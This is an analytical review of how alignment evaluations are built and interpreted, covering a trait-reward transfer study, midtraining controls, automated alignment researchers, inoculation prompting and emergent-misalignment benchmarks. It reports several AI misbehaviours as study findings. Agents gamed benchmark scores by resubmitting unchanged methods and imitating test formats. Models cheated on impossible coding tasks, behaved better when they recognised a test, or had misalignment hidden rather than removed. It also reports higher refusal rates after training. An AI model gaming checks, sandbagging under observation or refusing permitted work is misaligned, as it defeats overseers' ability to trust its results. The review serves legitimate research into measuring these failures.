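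The trait model's RL data was 5% trait conversations and 95% standard data. The baseline started from the same model and used the same compute, but trained only on standard data. This is a good comparison because anything the two models share, such as test items that leaked into pretraining, is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

On new conversations made by the same method, the trait model scored 0.607 on average and the baseline 0.406. Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran 53 other evaluations, which they describe as independently constructed. These covered deception, safety, health, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and scheming (secretly working against the developer or user). The trait model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for multiple significance tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were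 significant.

Three further runs changed what went into the 5%:

| The 5% of training data | Evaluations | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve subject areas (main run) | 53 | 44 higher, 30 of them significantly; 3 significantly lower |
| Health only | 19 on other subjects | 17 higher, 14 of them significantly; 1 significantly lower; average gain 11.3 points |
| All areas except health and science | Health and mental health | Gains similar to the main run's |
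| All areas, with rewards for general helpfulness instead of the traits | 10 | No significant gains |

The health-only run is the strongest evidence of transfer. Its training data had nothing to do with programming, yet it scored 0.400 for not cheating on impossible coding tasks, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. The run that excluded health and science data tests transfer in the other direction. According to the introduction, it improved across ten health and mental-health evaluations, but the results section includes scores for only four and no separate count of significant gains. Together, the two runs make it unlikely that shared subject matter explains the results.

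The helpfulness run used the same conversations as the main run, so training on those conversations is not enough to produce the gains. The gains depend on what the grader rewarded. But none of these runs shows whether the evaluations' graders reward the same things for reasons unrelated to the traits.

### Who built and graded the evaluations

The next step is to write a provenance record for the evaluations. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes some of the same ones in more detail. The table covers six, with graders as these two papers describe them:

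| Evaluation | Builder | Construction | Grader | Date | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | OpenAI, including 4 of the trait study's 8 authors | Health questions with criteria written by physicians | Not named | May 2025 | Paper |
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI, including 7 of the 8 | Real chats with clinicians | Not named | 2026 | Paper |
| Chain-of-thought deception | OpenAI | ChatGPT conversations selected because models often deceive in the last reply | A language model that reads the tested model's reasoning | December 2025 | Blog post |
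| Impossible coding tasks | OpenAI | Programming problems altered so that no honest solution can pass | Automatic software tests | 2025 | Papers that describe the tasks |
| Anti-scheming | Apollo Research and OpenAI | Situations that tempt a model to break rules secretly | Not named | September 2025 | Paper |
| DeceptionBench | A team with none of the 8 authors | Realistic scenarios that encourage deception | Not named | October 2025 | Paper |

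OpenAI helped build five of the six. These five are not typical of all 53, which include several public benchmarks from other groups, but at least 16 of the 53 use conversations from OpenAI's own products. The trait study's acknowledgements also list at least three people who co-authored the anti-scheming evaluations.

The trait study's authors helped design both the training rewards and the test, the same role an instruction designer has in a dataset written by many people. If they value a certain kind of answer, such as one that always states its uncertainty, they may reward it in both places. Removing health conversations from training doesn't prevent this. Shared authors do not make an evaluation invalid, though, and HealthBench's grading reflects more than these authors' views because physicians wrote its criteria.

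Sharing a grader between training and evaluation could have the same effect. Li and colleagues found that language models favour student models trained on their answers, and a model trained with RL could learn what a particular grader scores highly. The trait study doesn't name most of its graders, so readers can't check for this.

The impossible coding tasks largely avoid the problem. No honest solution can pass their software tests, so a model that passes must have cheated, whatever the grader's taste. The health-only model's gain of 26.4 points is therefore especially valuable evidence. However, on a related measure of misbehaviour in these tasks, reported in an appendix, the main trait model and the baseline had nearly equal rates, 49.7% and 47.3%. The size of the effect may therefore depend on how the researchers set up and score the tasks.

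### How much evidence 53 evaluations provide

A model that becomes more cautious may improve on many evaluations at once, so 53 related results are weaker evidence than 53 independent ones. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of 0.107 between pairs of evaluations. If all 53 evaluations count as one cluster with this correlation, the effective-size formula gives

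53 / (1 + 52 × 0.107) ≈ 8

Suppose trait training had no effect and each evaluation score was equally likely to go up or down. With 53 independent evaluations, 44 or more scores would go up less than once in a million times. With only 8 independent evaluations, 7 or more would go up about once in 28 times.

This calculation is only an illustration, because 0.107 measures whether models that score high on one evaluation also score high on another. The formula needs the correlation between errors in the measured gains, which shows whether a training run that happens to gain too much on one evaluation also tends to gain too much on the others. The 13 models differ in size, age and training, so their scores may be much more or much less correlated than those errors. The across-model correlation also depends on the analysis. After the researchers removed the effect of general capability, it fell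 to 0.063, which would give an effective size of about 12.

Measuring the right correlation requires several trait models and several baselines, each trained with a different random seed. Jagadeesh and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Their error bars account for the sampling of test items and responses, but not for variation between training runs.

In the study's capability tests, the trait model beat the baseline by 4.7 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and by 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Both differences are highly significant by the study's own statistical tests, although the trait data was not meant to teach either skill. Trait training may have helped by making the model more careful. But the baseline may also have turned out slightly worse by chance, which would inflate the gains on the alignment evaluations too.

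The extra runs make it less likely that luck alone explains the improvement. All three runs with trait rewards improved on the baseline, while the helpfulness run did not. If all five runs had been scored on the same tests and differed only by luck, the three trait runs would have had the three highest scores one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

One part of the study has no matched baseline. To test whether good behaviour survives later training, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The trait model's score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while the comparison model's fell by 0.36. However, the comparison model had not gone through RL, and the researchers acknowledge that extensive RL of any kind might have had the same protective effect.

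### Caution as a possible shared cue

Several of the traits involve admitting uncertainty and pointing out risks, and some evaluations may reward the same style. In one example, a user describes getting itchy eyes every spring and demands a definite diagnosis. Both models identify hay fever, but the trait model adds that it can't diagnose the user for certain online. A grader could prefer that answer because it is more honest, or because it sounds more responsible.

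The trait model also refused more often than the baseline, at 23.9% versus 13.2% on the alignment evaluations and 2.7% versus 1.5% in everyday chats. To check whether refusals explained the gains, the researchers selected test items that neither model had refused. The trait model still scored 0.110 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 20 evaluations.

However, seven of these 20 were the trait evaluations, which come from the same method as the training data. Without them, the average gain falls to 0.061. The gain was positive on 12 of the remaining 13, so refusals do not explain all of the improvement. But the gain was close to zero on chain-of-thought deception (−0.003) and anti-scheming (+0.002), so refusals may account for much of the improvement on those two.

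Another concern is that models sometimes recognise a test and behave better because of it. Jagadeesh and colleagues address this with the 16 evaluations based on real conversations, which look less like tests. The trait model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was only 3.6 points. Together with the overall average of 9.1, this implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37:

| Evaluations | Average gain (points) |
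|---|---|
| New conversations made by the training method | 20.1 |
| The 37 evaluations not based on real conversations | about 11.5 |
| The 16 evaluations based on real conversations | 3.6 |

One would expect this pattern if part of the improvement depended on resemblance to the training data or on the model recognising a test. It could also arise because the baseline already did well on real conversations and had less room to improve.

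The researchers accept that honesty in a health conversation and in a coding task may depend on one underlying tendency, which they see as part of their hypothesis rather than a flaw. They are right if the tendency is honesty itself, which is task content, but not if it is a cautious tone that graders happen to like, which would be a shared cue. To separate the two, the researchers could have another model rewrite the baseline's answers in the trait model's tone without changing their content, then grade them again to see how much tone alone raises the scores.

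The study therefore provides good evidence that rewarding certain behaviour in one subject area changes a model's behaviour in others. It provides weaker evidence of how much improvement outsiders would measure. A stronger study would repeat each run, name the graders, and ask a separate team to write new evaluations without seeing the trait descriptions.

### A control that trains in the opposite direction

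The midtraining study used a control that the trait study lacks. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and later training. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems that face a choice and behave well. It trained a second copy on documents in which the AI systems behave badly, and a third copy skipped midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

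The effects shrank as the evaluations moved away from the documents:

| Evaluation | Relation to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about AI systems facing similar choices | Close; some of the questions were the starting point for the documents | Good-behaviour documents best, no documents next, bad-behaviour documents worst |
| Conversations | Further away | The two document-trained models about equal on most evaluations, and equal to or better than the model with no documents |
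| Tasks for AI agents | Furthest away | No significant difference on average |

In the middle row, the bad-behaviour documents raised scores in conversations by about as much as the good-behaviour documents did, so the good examples are unlikely to be the reason for the increase. Without this opposite condition, the researchers would have compared the good-behaviour documents only with no documents, and the higher scores would have looked like successful transfer. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment, whether the documents describe good or bad behaviour, may make the subject more prominent in the model's later behaviour.

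These results come from one run per condition and one collection of documents. They do not contradict the trait study, which rewarded a model's own behaviour instead of showing it stories about other AI systems. The helpfulness run in the trait study also partly addresses the same question, because it showed that the conversations alone had little effect. A run that rewarded the opposite of each trait would be a stronger test. If it lowered scores on the 53 evaluations, the content of the rewards would be a much more convincing explanation.

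### Held-out benchmarks for automated researchers

Independent tests matter even more when someone optimises a model directly for specific benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods that reduce problems such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each of ten problems, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names but not the test items. The best result was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 methods, so luck probably inflated its score.

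Chen and colleagues also chose a held-out benchmark for each problem, which they never mentioned to the agents. It had to test the same mechanism as the other benchmarks but with data from a different distribution. Four of their choices show how much the degree of separation varied:

| Problem | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Held-out benchmark | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Some games from Machiavelli, a set of text adventures, and InstrumentalEval | Other Machiavelli games | New scenarios |
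| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivacyLens and part of PrivaCI-Bench | Another part of PrivaCI-Bench | A different privacy law |
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | DeceptionBench | A new dataset with other reasons to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection and Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | A new dataset in which the model uses tools |

For power seeking and privacy, the held-out items come from the same benchmark as some of the optimised ones, so they share authors and much of their construction method. The two sets are more independent for deception and prompt injection. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems, but this result is more informative for problems where the two sets are more independent.

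The requirement of a common mechanism also limits the claim. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and do not expect a fix for one to work on the other. Success on DeceptionBench therefore supports a claim about lying under pressure, not about deception in general.

The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods. They recognise that this turned the held-out benchmark into a validation set, so they used Petri for the final test. In Petri, one language model invents scenarios and talks to the tested model, while another judges the conversation. The selected methods reduced the problem in almost every comparison. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the scenarios and judged the results, and it belongs to the same family as the model behind the agents. A judge from another developer would make the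 test more independent.

In a later experiment, an agent optimised Petri scores directly while training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so those scores were no longer an independent test of that model.

The agents sometimes tried to weaken the separation. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of these attempts produced a method that the paper reports as its result. Hiding the test items does not prevent an agent from imitating the format, because an agent that has a benchmark's name may also have learned its format. A held-out benchmark with a different format makes imitation less rewarding.

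### Fixed prompts and formats

A fixed prompt can also link fine-tuning data to a test. If every training example has the same system prompt, the model may learn to show the new behaviour mainly when that prompt is present. A test with the same prompt will then overstate how broadly the behaviour generalises, while a test with a different prompt may miss it.

The problem is especially serious when the technique under study changes the prompt. In inoculation prompting, a developer whose training data contain some bad behaviour adds an instruction asking for that behaviour to every example. After training, the developer leaves the instruction out, hoping that the model will behave well. But leaving it out also makes the test less like the training data, and this change alone could suppress whatever the model has learned.

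Suppose a developer fine-tunes three copies of a model on the same harmful advice and tests them all with an ordinary system prompt:

| System prompt in training | Harmful answers in the test |
|---|---|
| The ordinary prompt | 30% |
| An irrelevant sentence, the same in every example | 18% |
| An instruction to give harmful advice | 10% |

Only 8 of the 20 points of harm that the instruction seems to prevent are evidence that its meaning matters, because the irrelevant sentence prevents 12 points just by being absent from the test.

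The developer should also test each copy with the prompt from its training. If the copy trained with the irrelevant sentence gives harmful answers 30% of the time when that sentence is in the prompt, it learned the behaviour fully and tied it to the prompt. Rewording the prompt in each training example makes it a less reliable marker, although the harmful behaviour may then spread more widely. The developer should also check whether the model still learns something it was supposed to learn from the same data, such as a writing style. If the style disappears along with the harm, the technique has suppressed learning in general instead of selecting what the model learns.

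Formatting can have similar effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the measured rate of misalignment depended strongly on response format. It also cites evidence that some remedies only hide the problem, so that models pass standard tests but misbehave when a particular context triggers them.

### Removing the training domain from the test

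Domingues and colleagues study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. For example, models trained to write insecure code have suggested violence when asked about topics other than programming. A test for emergent misalignment has to exclude the behaviour the model was directly trained to show.

Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, EMERGE, contains 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. GPT-5 assigned each item to one of 15 subject areas, and people reviewed the labels. Before testing a fine-tuned model, the researchers remove all items in the subject area of its training data. For instance, a model trained on insecure code is not tested on requests for malware. They also leave out any behaviour with fewer than 100 items remaining.

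Twelve of the 13 training datasets had a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so neither the training prompts nor the wording of the test items can explain the misalignment by itself.

They measured the change in each behaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, while a rise from 2% to 22% gives 0.2, although both are 20 percentage points. This matters for deception, where the rates before fine-tuning were already 46% to 70%. Averaged over the behaviours and datasets, the change ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The Qwen result may reflect the training method more than the model's resistance, because the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which left large parts of that model unchanged.

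Removing a subject area from the test is a clear and repeatable rule, but it may leave the trained behaviour in. Suppose a model trained to give false financial advice then gives false answers about history. The subject is new, but the model may simply have learned to give false answers. Domingues and colleagues deal with the most obvious cases by reporting a behaviour separately if the training data target it directly. A stricter test would also remove items that require the same action in another subject.

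Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, as in the trait study. Repeating even a few combinations would show how much of the difference between models is due to chance.

### Misalignment that a general test misses

Independent tests can also make training look safer than it is. In the EMERGE study, training on one dataset of insecure code led to no misaligned answers on eight questions that researchers often use to detect emergent misalignment, but the same training increased discrimination by 0.18 on the scale above.

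Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, show that harm can be confined to situations that resemble the training data. They fine-tuned models on good advice that would be bad elsewhere. For example, advising researchers to keep their data helps others repeat the work, but advising an app developer to keep users' personal data may violate the users' privacy. A second training set covered choosing farm animals by sex, and its test covered equal treatment of people. A third contained factual descriptions of dangerous acts, and its test covered physical safety.

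These are the shares of misaligned answers for Llama-3-8B:

| Test | Before training | Trained on choosing animals by sex | Trained on keeping and sharing data | Trained on dangerous acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Privacy | 2.2% | 7.6% | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| Physical safety | 20.9% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 27.2% |
| General emergent-misalignment questions | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

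In each of the first three rows, the highest rate came from the matching training set. A developer who ran only the general questions would have seen a rate of at most 1.8% and might have concluded that the training was harmless. To support that conclusion, a developer also needs tests designed to resemble the training data but where the learned behaviour would be wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each training example together with a matching test question, and another model then made the questions more challenging. The 28.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often the model would mishandle ordinary privacy questions. Each training example and its test question share an author, a structure and much of their wording. When Bakman and colleagues reworded the privacy questions, the rates fell but stayed well above those before training, so similar wording explains only part of the increase. Privacy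 questions from real users, collected without reference to the training examples, would give a better estimate of the risk.

The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by adding to the 1,000 training examples. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but adding good answers from the test's own subject area did. But after this fix, privacy is no longer a new context for the model. To find out whether the fix works more widely, a developer has to find another context in which the same advice would be wrong, and keep it out of training.
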